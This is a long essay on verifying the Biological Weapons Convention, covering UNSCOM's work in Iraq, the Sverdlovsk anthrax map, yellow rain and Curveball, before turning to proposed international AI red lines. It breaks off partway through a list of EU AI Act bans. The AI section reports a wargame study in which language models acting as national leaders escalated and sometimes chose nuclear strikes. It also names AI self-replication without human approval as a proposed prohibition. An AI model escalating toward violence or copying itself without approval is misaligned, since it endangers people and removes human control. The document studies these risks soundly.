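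The last reason was political. In 1994 Britain and the United States gave Russia confidential accounts of their old weapons programs. Russia's account that October fell well short of what they expected. But both governments wanted other things from Moscow that seemed easier to get, and the meetings stopped after 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, about the process, but Christopher did not reply.

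### How UNSCOM made its case in Iraq

Iraq could not demand return visits. It had just lost the Gulf War, and the UN Security Council kept up trade sanctions and an oil embargo while UNSCOM looked for banned weapons.

American and Israeli agencies had been warning of an Iraqi biological weapons program since the late 1980s, so Carnegie Endowment (2010) overstates the failure when it lists Iraq's prewar program among those the CIA missed. But the bombing campaign showed that the agencies did not know where most of the program was. According to Smithson, they correctly identified Salman Pak, a research site, and coalition aircraft bombed it. The aircraft also destroyed an infant milk factory that had no part in the program and struck 19 storage bunkers, none of which held the filled biological weapons. Al Hakam, the factory Iraq had built specifically to produce germs, survived because nobody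 had identified it. A vaccine plant at Al Daura also survived. Analysts knew about it, but it lacked the heavy security they were looking for.

Iraq told UNSCOM that it had never had a biological weapons program. It admitted only to basic military research at Salman Pak between 1986 and 1990, by 10 staff who had written 10 papers. From the first biological inspection in 1991, some inspectors did not believe this. The earliest clues were that Iraq's lists of civilian laboratories and equipment changed from one declaration to the next, sometimes contradicting each other, and that inspectors found equipment had been moved between visits without notice.

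In autumn 1994 UNSCOM changed its approach and tried to draw up what Britain's official Iraq Inquiry later described as a "material balance", comparing everything relevant that Iraq had acquired with what Iraq could account for. The most telling item was growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. According to UNSCOM's April 1995 report to the Security Council (United Nations, 1995), an Iraqi state import agency had bought nearly 39 tons in 1988, supposedly for hospitals to use in diagnosing patients, but Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year.

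At that rate the purchase would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five years. Hospitals could have used at most about a ton, or less than 3 percent of it, before the guarantee ran out. The media also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although diagnostic laboratories normally buy packages of a kilogram or less. The shipment did not include the types that hospitals used most.

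Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake. Inspectors found 22 tons still in storage, and Iraq said the missing 17 had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed them after the war. It claimed to have sent none to areas without riots, such as Baghdad. UNSCOM then learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which made a one-time mistake hard to believe. Iraq also produced documents to support its story but later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

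Other records, and gaps in the records, pointed to Al Hakam, which Iraq described as an animal feed factory. The plans included costly air filtration that such a factory would not need. When inspectors asked for one building's ventilation plan, Iraqi officials said that page was missing. Iraq had falsified a certificate to hide that a piece of equipment was going to Al Hakam. It also could not produce any public announcement of the plant, which would have been one of the largest of its kind in the world. Nassir al-Hindawi, whose proposal had revived the program, told CNN in 2003 that he had been instructed to call the plant peaceful, but that "the inspectors were not fooled" (The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*).

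No single clue proved that Iraq had made weapons. In April 1995 UNSCOM reported only a "high risk" that Iraq had used the materials to produce germs for weapons, and said it could not declare its monitoring complete. This was a problem for Iraq, which needed a good report to get sanctions lifted. That spring Iraq offered to settle the biological question if UNSCOM first closed all its other inquiries, according to UNSCOM's June report (United Nations, 1995).

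The events that followed affect how much credit the inspectors deserve. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) gives UNSCOM's chronology. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive program and produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. It repeated the denial in a supposedly complete declaration in early August. On 7 August Hussein Kamal, who had directed the program, left for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, and on 20 August UNSCOM obtained a large collection of documents.

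Inspectors and sanctions forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological agents before Kamal defected, as the Middle East Policy Council also notes. His defection then led Iraq to disclose the weapons themselves. Kelly's claim that Iraq, like the Soviet Union, denied everything until an important defector came forward is therefore only partly true. Iraqi officials blamed Kamal for hiding the program from his superiors, but Smithson writes that Saddam had personally approved the false story about Al Hakam in 1991.

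UNSCOM acknowledged in its last major report, included in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it during the commission's first four years. UNSCOM had generally accepted Iraq's declarations at face value, so it reported progress that it later had to take back.

### Powers that no treaty body has

UNSCOM's inspectors could arrive without notice, interview staff, copy records, take samples and photograph sites from the air. By early 1995 they were monitoring about 80 biological sites, including breweries and hospitals, and had 16 cameras at Al Hakam alone. They could demand any document, and UNSCOM, not Iraq, decided what was relevant. Other governments had to share what they knew, and foreign suppliers confirmed orders that Iraq denied placing. The United States lent U-2 spy planes. American analysts at first objected when inspectors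 disagreed with their reading of the photographs, but Smithson reports that the analysts' work improved after the two groups began studying the photographs together.

Treaty bodies have some of these powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can make routine visits and inspections requested by a suspicious member. But as Wasil and colleagues explain, the nuclear agency can only report a violation, and the Security Council decides whether to act on it. UNSCOM worked for the Council from the start, under an embargo that would remain until Iraq satisfied the Council. Iraq had to disclose everything and UNSCOM had to verify it, so a gap in the records counted against Iraq, whereas in most treaty disputes the accuser has to prove the charge.

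Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991, and even with these powers inspectors could not establish how many there had been. In January 1999 UNSCOM said it still had no firm basis for a material balance of Iraq's biological program. Items that Iraq could not account for might have been hidden, destroyed or never made, but in 2003 the American and British governments wrongly assumed that Iraq still had such weapons.

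Kelly thought it unlikely that anyone would impose even a remotely similar system on Russia, which could veto it in the Security Council. The Iraqi case therefore shows what determined inspectors can find, but it provides little evidence about what a powerful state would let them inspect.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

UNSCOM and the trilateral teams already had good reason to suspect the countries they inspected. A treaty body would also have to inspect honest states, so it would have to pick out rare violators from among them, the same problem that software has when it searches declarations.

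Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 sites in the world look lawful and 10 of them are violating the treaty. If inspectors catch 80 percent of the violators and wrongly flag 5 percent of the honest sites, they will flag 8 violators and about 500 honest sites, so less than 2 percent of the flagged sites will be violators. If a second team then checks only the flagged sites, using independent evidence and making errors at the same rates, it will flag about 6 of the 8 violators and 25 of the 500 honest sites. About 20 percent of the sites flagged by both teams will be violators.

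| Checks a site has failed | Violators still flagged | Honest sites still flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| One | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| Two | 6.4 | about 25 | 20% |
| Three | 5.1 | about 1 | 80% |

A violator fails a check 80 percent of the time and an honest site 5 percent of the time, so each failed check multiplies the odds that a site is guilty by 16. Those odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 1 to 62 after one failed check, 1 to 4 after two and 4 to 1 after three. But each check also clears a fifth of the remaining violators.

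The improvement depends on the checks being independent, which is difficult to arrange. A lawful laboratory that protects a military or commercial secret may look suspicious to every team that visits, for the same reason each time. If half of the 500 wrongly flagged sites were like this, a second check would still flag more than 260 honest sites, and only about 2.4 percent of the sites flagged twice would be violators. Repeating the same inspection would then be nearly useless, so inspectors would need a different kind of evidence, or enough access to see what the secret was. Import records, hospital consumption, building plans and suppliers' files helped UNSCOM because they came from different places, and Iraq could not easily make them all agree.

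Prior information makes an even larger difference. Smithson lists five places where Iraq produced biological agents. If five of the 80 sites UNSCOM monitored had been violators, the same imperfect inspection would have flagged four of them and about four compliant sites. A site flagged once would have been a violator about half the time, and a site flagged twice 94 percent of the time. This is why a defector's information was so valuable to the trilateral teams. They knew where to go and could compare their hosts' explanations with the defector's account.

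The arithmetic therefore supports using several kinds of evidence, giving inspectors a right to return, and treating a flag as a reason to ask questions rather than as an accusation. The suspicion that led to the visit to Evans Medical was unfounded, and the visit ended with an explanation. A false alarm like that does little damage if inspectors can resolve it quickly and privately, but far more if a government announces it first.

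Inspections can be useful even if most flags are wrong, because a government thinking of cheating cares about its own chance of being caught. If inspectors visited 500 of the 10,000 sites each year, chosen at random, and sent a second team to every site they flagged, they would have about 25 false alarms a year, and the second check would clear all but about one. A single secret site would have a 3.2 percent chance of being flagged both times in any one year, but about a 28 percent chance over ten years. That is close to the 30 percent that Alva Myrdal thought might be enough to deter a cheat. A program with several sites would run a higher risk.

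Koblentz objects that this kind of deterrence works only on governments that do not much want the weapons. A state that wants to overturn the existing order may value them enough to accept the risk. He also points out that honest states insist on secrecy to protect their defenses and companies, which makes it easier for dishonest states to hide. Iraq supports his first point, because Saddam concealed his program for four years while sanctions blocked the country's oil exports. The Soviet case is more mixed, because the prospect of chemical weapons inspectors led the Politburo to plan to destroy its germ stocks but not to end its research.

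## How were violations proved, and what happened to the accused?

UNSCOM could search Iraq because Iraq had just lost a war. Elsewhere, governments that suspected a violation had to rely on an unexplained epidemic, refugees' accounts or a defector's testimony. The United States made four major accusations on evidence of this kind between 1980 and 2003. Two were right, one was wrong and one was very probably wrong.

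### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. American intelligence had a good idea of the cause within a year. According to Smithson, a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment of March 1980 relied on four Soviet informants, the most important a physician who had talked to doctors treating the patients. The informants described a loud bang at a military complex, the deaths of seven or eight reservists who had been inside it, and symptoms that did not fit anthrax from infected meat. The U.S. government asked Moscow about the outbreak that month, while the BWC's parties were holding their first review conference. Soviet officials answered that people had eaten meat from sick animals.

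This answer was plausible, because anthrax had existed among the region's livestock since before 1917 and animals south of the city had died of it that spring. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, with 64 deaths. Matthew Meselson, who had been asking to send independent scientists to the city, thought their case was reasonable but needed more evidence.

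Meselson's team finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the epidemic from other sources, as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes. They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate the families, and checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews about 43 of the dead and 9 survivors to learn where each had been before falling ill. The team identified 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

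The team then mapped the 66 patients whose homes and workplaces they knew, placing each at their probable daytime location during the week of 2 April. Fifty-seven fell within a narrow strip about four kilometers long, which ran from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages beyond the city along the same line, as far as 50 kilometers away.

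Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere in the city helped to establish the date. They were reservists who had attended daytime classes at an army base beside Compound 19, starting on Monday, 2 April. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April. Records from the city's airport show that between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, when it did so for most of the day. During the rest of the month, the wind came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of the reports.

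Infected meat cannot explain this pattern. It would have sickened people according to where they shopped and ate, and there is no reason for those places to lie in a straight line downwind of a military laboratory. Russian pathologists had also found that the victims inhaled the bacteria. The map, the weather records and the autopsies came from different people and could have contradicted one another, but they agreed. A Russian official objected that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the facility. The team replied that a cloud widens as it drifts, so the number of people it reaches falls more slowly than its concentration.

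The team could not explain why nobody under 24 appears among the cases. The death toll is also uncertain. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a recent review, cites witnesses who put it at about 105 and an article that claimed as many as a thousand.

Meselson called the findings "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *anthrax probe points to military lab*. They proved where the anthrax came from, fifteen years after the outbreak, but not that the BWC had been violated. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been developing a better vaccine, which Article I permits. A leak from a vaccine laboratory would have produced the same map of cases as a leak from a weapons plant, so only people who had worked in the program could say what the anthrax was for. Ken Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

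### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its communist allies for use against resistance forces in Laos and Cambodia. He said Soviet forces were using the same poisons in Afghanistan. If he was right, Moscow was violating both the Geneva Protocol and the BWC. Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, reports that the alleged attacks in Laos alone numbered 260 by the end of 1981, with at least 6,500 deaths.

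Most of the witnesses were Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight the Laotian communists. Many had since fled to camps in Thailand. They said aircraft released a yellow liquid that sounded like rain on the roofs, and that people then vomited, bled and died. Some handed over leaves with yellow spots. A University of Minnesota laboratory reported finding trichothecenes, which are toxins produced by molds, on plant fragments from Cambodia. American officials later reported them in the blood and urine of alleged victims.

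In January 1982 a British government scientist looked at a sample of yellow rain under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. American officials argued that the Soviets had added the pollen on purpose. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that it came from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots contained the same mixture, which would be strange in a factory product. Many of the grains were also hollow, as pollen is after bees digest it. When a colleague of Meselson's described the spots to Thomas Seeley, an entomologist who had studied the region's honeybees, Seeley thought they were bee droppings.

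Nobody yet knew whether these bees defecated together. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee specialist watched a swarm near Chiang Mai fly almost too high to see and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within minutes. Chinese villagers had reported similar showers in 1976, called them yellow rain and feared they were poison. In *The Yellow Rain Affair*, Meselson and Robinson (2008) add that refugees who said they had witnessed attacks identified bee droppings on leaves as the poison.

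The toxin findings did not hold up well either. Tucker reports that an American army laboratory tested more than 80 samples and found no trichothecenes. A British laboratory found none in about 70, including parts of samples that had tested positive in Minnesota. Defenders of the accusation replied that the toxins had decayed in storage, and a U.S. Navy researcher found that they disappear from a leaf in less than a week. But refugees needed about two weeks to walk out of Laos, so the toxins should have disappeared from many of their samples before testing.

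American officials also asked leading questions in the interviews and let Hmong military leaders choose the witnesses, many of whom hoped that cooperating would win them asylum. Guillemin examined records of 217 interviews and found only five people who described the full set of symptoms in the American report.

*Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, a 2007 study by Katz and Singer, reached the opposite conclusion. Katz and Singer went through 8,529 pages of declassified documents, divided the evidence into 12 blocks, ranked each for reliability and compared how well it fitted rival explanations. They found strong support for the view that somebody used chemical or biological weapons, though they did not think a definitive judgment was possible. Trichothecenes were found in samples from 26 of the 146 people tested and in none of the government's control samples. Between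 1979 and 1982, refugees' reports agreed with other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths, more than 60 percent of the time. Bees also could not explain the reports from Afghanistan.

These points are weaker than they look. People under bombardment will report attacks at the times and places of real battles, whether or not the aircraft carry poison. The laboratory results also depended partly on the intelligence they appeared to confirm, because officials counted a blood sample as positive if either a urine test or a highly credible intelligence report of an attack supported it. Canadian scientists had found trichothecenes in 5 of 270 Thais who claimed no attack, which suggests that the toxins could come from ordinary food. Katz and Singer's method gave the right answers when they tested it on Sverdlovsk and on Sherlock Holmes stories, but they already knew those answers and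 accept that an analyst's bias can affect the rankings.

Most scientists now accept the bee explanation, according to Distillations' *The Mystery of Yellow Rain* (2018), so the toxin charge is very probably wrong. It is harder to rule out that another chemical harmed some villagers, and even Meselson and Robinson accept that troops used riot-control agents. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation, though Robert Gates, at his 1991 confirmation hearing to lead the CIA, admitted that the agency's claim about chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been false. The matter is still painful for many Hmong. Mai Der Vang, a daughter of Hmong refugees, based her book of poems *Yellow Rain* partly on the declassified files, according to National Security Archive (2022).

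The affair hurt the United States more than those it accused. In 1994 three U.S. Army scientists called it "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation". The affair probably also made the correct American account of Sverdlovsk easier to dismiss.

### Two defectors and a private protest

Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in late October 1989 according to Hoffman, could explain what the buildings in satellite photographs were for. Britain shared what he said with the United States but not with the public, and The Spectator (1993) wrote that his name had never appeared in the British press. His Irish Times obituary, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, credits him with first alerting Western intelligence to the extent of the program.

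President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in early December 1989 but did not mention the subject. Soviet officials expected questions anyway. According to Hoffman, an internal memorandum of 19 December recorded a decision to keep telling foreigners that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes, while hinting that the military compound might be involved.

The American and British ambassadors delivered their protest on 14 May 1990. A few days later the American secretary of state, James Baker, privately gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper setting out what the United States knew. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev at Camp David in June, and Baker delivered a second paper in July. Officials met in Moscow at the end of that month to draft a reply, and Shevardnadze's talking points for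 Baker on 1 August included the line "We have no biological weapons." He later alluded to the episode in his memoirs and wrote that lying "is always unproductive".

The private protest led to the laboratory visits of 1991, but it also let Soviet leaders lie without embarrassment at home or abroad. Going public would have been risky too, because in 1990 the case relied heavily on one man's testimony, and after yellow rain many people would have doubted another American accusation.

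Alibek defected in the fall of 1992, after Russian president Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the program existed. His testimony therefore added detail to what Pasechnik and the visits had largely established. Some of his testimony was wrong, including his claim about missile warheads.

Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the 1979 outbreak. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause." But by September the chairman of the committee Yeltsin had created to oversee biological and chemical disarmament was doubting that the anthrax came from the military facility. He promised an investigation, but its results had not appeared when Meselson and colleagues published theirs two years later. In January 1993 The Spectator reported signs that officials were disobeying Yeltsin's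 spring 1992 order to stop biological weapons work.

Russia made biological weapons work a crime in 1993, dropped the offense in 1996 and restored part of it in 2003, without declaring any of these changes to the other parties to the treaty. In several of the well-known official admissions, read in context, officials conceded neither an offensive program nor a breach of the treaty. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the government now says it has no stockpile and does no illegal work. Yeltsin's admission did not bind his successors, who could withdraw it without having to explain away much physical evidence because no foreign team had inspected the military laboratories.

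### Force on weak evidence: Sudan and Iraq

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, in retaliation for the bombing of two American embassies. The Clinton administration's charge mainly concerned chemical weapons. It said that the factory had made the nerve agent VX for Osama bin Laden's organization. Tucker notes that the public evidence was a single soil sample, secretly collected near the factory, that contained an ingredient of VX. No neutral laboratory had confirmed the result, nobody had tested control samples for a similar contaminant such as a pesticide, and officials could not document who had handled the sample.

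The evidence about Iraq in 2003 looked much stronger. On 5 February Colin Powell, then secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons factories mounted on trucks and railway cars. He cited an eyewitness, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom intelligence agencies called Curveball. The engineer had sought asylum in Germany and talked to German intelligence, which sent the Americans about a hundred reports. The number of reports made the evidence look stronger than it was, because they all came from one man, and CIA analysts could not interview him. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in February they visited the site he had described. They found a wall where he had said trucks drove in and out.

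The United States and Britain invaded in March. American forces soon found two trailers, which the CIA described as mobile germ factories. But the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for filling weather balloons with hydrogen. It found no biological weapons and no sign of a weapons program after 1996. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its prewar judgments about Iraq's banned weapons. In 2011 Curveball admitted that he had made up his story.

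Pasechnik and Curveball each told Western agencies about a hidden program that photographs could not confirm. British and American experts could question Pasechnik at length, and their visits to the institutes he had described supported his account. Curveball's account failed a similar check, but the governments planning the war did not reconsider. This mistake was easier to make because Iraq had lied for four years to hide a real program, which gave others little reason to believe its denials, even when they were true.

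How much proof an accuser needs depends on what it plans to do. Tucker suggests that a charge that is more likely true than false may be enough to express concern or request an inspection. Punishment calls for something close to the standard of a criminal trial. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told Tucker that intelligence judgments are not court cases and that rigid standards would let violators escape. Meselson and his colleagues answered that officials in the yellow rain case had skipped ordinary checks and treated a hypothesis as a conclusion.

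Suppose that acting against an innocent state does *k* times as much harm as failing to act against a guilty one. An accuser should then act only if the probability of guilt is above *k* / (1 + *k*), which is 50 percent when the two mistakes are equally harmful. A private question does very little harm to an innocent state, so *k* might be one-ninth, and a probability above 10 percent would justify asking. If attacking an innocent country is 19 times as bad as leaving a guilty one alone, the probability must be above 95 percent. These values of *k* are invented, but by this reasoning the suspicions about Iraq justified sending inspectors long before they could have justified a war.

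### What the formal procedures achieved

The parties have held only two formal consultative meetings under Article V of the BWC, and neither concerned the Soviet, Iraqi or South African program. Cuba called for one in 1997, alleging that an American crop-spraying plane crossing the island in October 1996 had released *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages potatoes and other crops. The insect appeared in Matanzas province that December. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to show his position to a Cuban airliner. The insect had already been spreading through the Caribbean for years, so it could have reached Cuba without a deliberate release. The parties met in Geneva in August 1997. In December the chairman, Ian Soutar of Britain, reported that they could not reach a definitive conclusion because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

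Russia called for the other meeting in 2022, a few months after invading Ukraine, alleging that the United States was funding military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The American and Ukrainian governments said the laboratories protected public health and were funded by a program set up to secure dangerous materials after the Soviet collapse. The parties met in August and September, but their report required consensus, so it could record only that they disagreed.

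In October Russia became the first state to file a complaint under Article VI. Its draft resolution would have created a commission of all 15 Security Council members to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even if no member had a veto. The Lieber Institute calls the Russian allegations false and points out that such charges do not lead to independent fact-finding. The accused state therefore has no way to clear its name, and the accuser can keep repeating the charge.

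The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged chemical or biological weapons use without going through the Security Council. This procedure grew partly out of the yellow rain allegations. In December 1980 the General Assembly voted 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, to send experts to investigate the reports of chemical warfare. Laos and Vietnam refused them entry, so they could only interview refugees, and in 1982 they reported that they could neither prove the allegations nor disregard them. In 1987 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate any report of chemical or biological weapons use that a member state brought to his attention, and the Security Council endorsed this the next year. He keeps a list of experts and laboratories that governments have offered for these investigations.

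No permanent member can veto such an investigation, but the experts still need permission to enter a country. Secretaries-General have used the power for chemical weapons, most recently in Syria in 2013, and never for biological ones. The power covers only the use of weapons. A Secretary-General could have sent a team to Laos with that government's consent, but nobody had the right under this power to enter Biopreparat, which was making weapons without using them.

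### Why nobody was punished under the treaty

The BWC contains no penalties, and Moscow could veto any investigation under Article VI. Western governments never filed a complaint against it, even after the visits convinced them that Pasechnik was right. A complaint would have put their other aims in Moscow at risk and was unlikely to lead to an investigation.

Delay also protected the violators. By the time Meselson and colleagues published their map, the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia had apologized in part. South Africa's white minority government left office in 1994, before much was known about Project Coast. The new government tried Wouter Basson, the project's former leader, on charges including murder and fraud, and a judge acquitted him in 2002. No other state brought a complaint under the treaty.

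Iraq suffered heavily, but from Security Council sanctions rather than action under the BWC. The Council imposed the sanctions because Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990, and after the war it made the removal of banned weapons a condition for lifting them. Governments have also acted alone. Since 2020, for example, the United States has restricted trade with several Russian military research institutes.

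Roberts (2001) found that states had developed a substantial set of political, military and economic tools for responding to violations of arms treaties in general. He argued that the major powers' special status in the United Nations increasingly depended on their ability to enforce the treaties. That gives them a reason to act against a country like Iraq, but it doesn't help when the violator is a major power.

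The lack of punishment weakens Alva Myrdal's case for modest inspections, which assumed that exposure would have serious consequences for the violator. If the penalty is only a tenth of what the program is worth, cheating remains worthwhile unless the chance of exposure is above 91 percent. The Soviet leaders who approved the program faced an even smaller penalty, since most were dead or out of office by the time Yeltsin admitted it.

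## Which AI uses might be banned, and how much do they resemble biological weapons?

The Soviet government violated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) for sixteen years and nobody punished it. Campaigners still cite the treaty as a precedent for outright international bans on dangerous uses or behaviors of AI, which they call red lines. By early December 2026, no worldwide treaty prohibited any use of AI by name, but governments had discussed several candidates for a ban, some of which resemble biological weapons much more than others.

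### A deadline at the end of 2026

Scientists took up the idea before most diplomats did. In March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award for computer science, met in Beijing and called for red lines in AI development, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Their list included AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction.

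The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" with strong means of enforcement. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the body that inspects chemical weapons sites, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

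The organizers distinguished between uses of AI, such as a government's mass surveillance of its citizens, and behaviors of AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission. They gave examples of both but endorsed none, and left the choice to scientists and diplomats. This made the Call easy to sign for people with quite different fears, but it gave governments no text to negotiate. Britain, by contrast, proposed a full draft treaty on biological weapons in 1969, before the superpowers had agreed to negotiate one.

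Governments have not reached the agreement that the Call asked for, but they have issued weaker statements. In September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers declared in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". (Frontier models are the most capable models of their time.) The signatories asked companies to test models before release and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The leaders of Germany, Canada and South Africa signed, but the United States and China did not.

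On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed another text in Paris, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The signatories agreed to work on common methods for evaluating frontier models and on sharing reports of serious incidents. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and to keep the means to shut down models under their control. The declaration contains no prohibitions. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French safety group that helped to organize the Call for red lines, said the text was too weak.

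The American government preferred promises from companies. At the end of September, AI executives signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026).

States signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and agreed to exchange information about their laboratories only in 1986. With AI, they are setting up the exchange of information before there is a ban for it to support. That order may be sensible, because the information could help negotiators decide what to prohibit. But a government that reports an AI incident today is not admitting that it broke any rule, so the reports cannot yet expose a violation.

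### Weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, have come closest to a treaty. Diplomats have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Most of the serious proposals would not ban all of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, wants to prohibit those with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and to regulate the rest. In 2023 its president and the UN Secretary-General asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

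The treaty's review conference in November 2026 was the last realistic chance to meet that date. Russia blocked the agenda at the opening. Løvold (2026), who openly supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text changed over the rest of the week. Early on, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every important word had disputed alternatives, and delegates were discussing whether to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain.

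A draft mandate on autonomous weapons called for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were later removed. Under the final version, a group of government experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). BWC negotiators made a similar compromise in 2022 with the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", and were still arguing about it four years later.

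The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference works by consensus, so a single refusal could block one. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia argues that the existing law of war governs autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty answer that governments wrote that law for people making decisions in battle and did not foresee software that selects targets. The Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, called the compromise a significant step forward. Løvold thinks supporters will have to pursue a treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned antipersonnel landmines in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China.

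### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

The United States and China have already accepted one narrow limit. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* overstates this agreement by saying that it also bars giving AI "critical command-and-control decisions", when it covered only the decision to use the weapons. It was a political statement with no text to ratify, and Russia had no part in it.

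Two years later President Trump and Xi went further, at least in words. On 20 November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). At the time, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding rule on autonomous weapons. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Human involvement could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switched the system on. In September the two governments had also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

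Experiments give some reason for caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in a simulated world. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. They chose peaceful actions most often, but all five escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study found similar behavior in 12 newer models. The games had no real stakes, and the models are now old. The results are better evidence that such systems are hard to predict than that any particular system would start a war.

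Leaders have little wish to hand over this decision anyway. The journalist David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation in the 1980s, but then built a system that left the last step to officers in a bunker. Armed forces do want AI in the systems that support the decision, however. The American military's plan to use AI to link its sensors and commanders includes nuclear command and communications, as Fujimoto and Benz point out. The 2024 statement does not address the case of a president who formally controls the launch but has only minutes to decide, based on an AI system's warning.

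### Pathogens designed with AI

AI developers and biologists worry that AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Article I of the BWC already prohibits states from making such a pathogen as a weapon, with or without AI, because it covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". Article IV also requires governments to stop people on their territory from doing so.

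A rule against software that can help design a pathogen would also catch software that helps design vaccines, which is the kind of overlap the purpose test exists to avoid. The Call's examples include a ban on systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Blog Watch's *AI red lines*. The Paris signatories promised only to give particular attention to the misuse of frontier models for biological and other such weapons. The BWC's parties have no body that could assess the risk, because they have failed for years to set up the science mechanism that would do it. Trump's 2025 offer of an AI verification system concerned detecting weapons programs, so it would not restrict design software.

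### Surveillance and the European list

The European Union has gone further than any international body. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited several uses outright:

- scoring people on their social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
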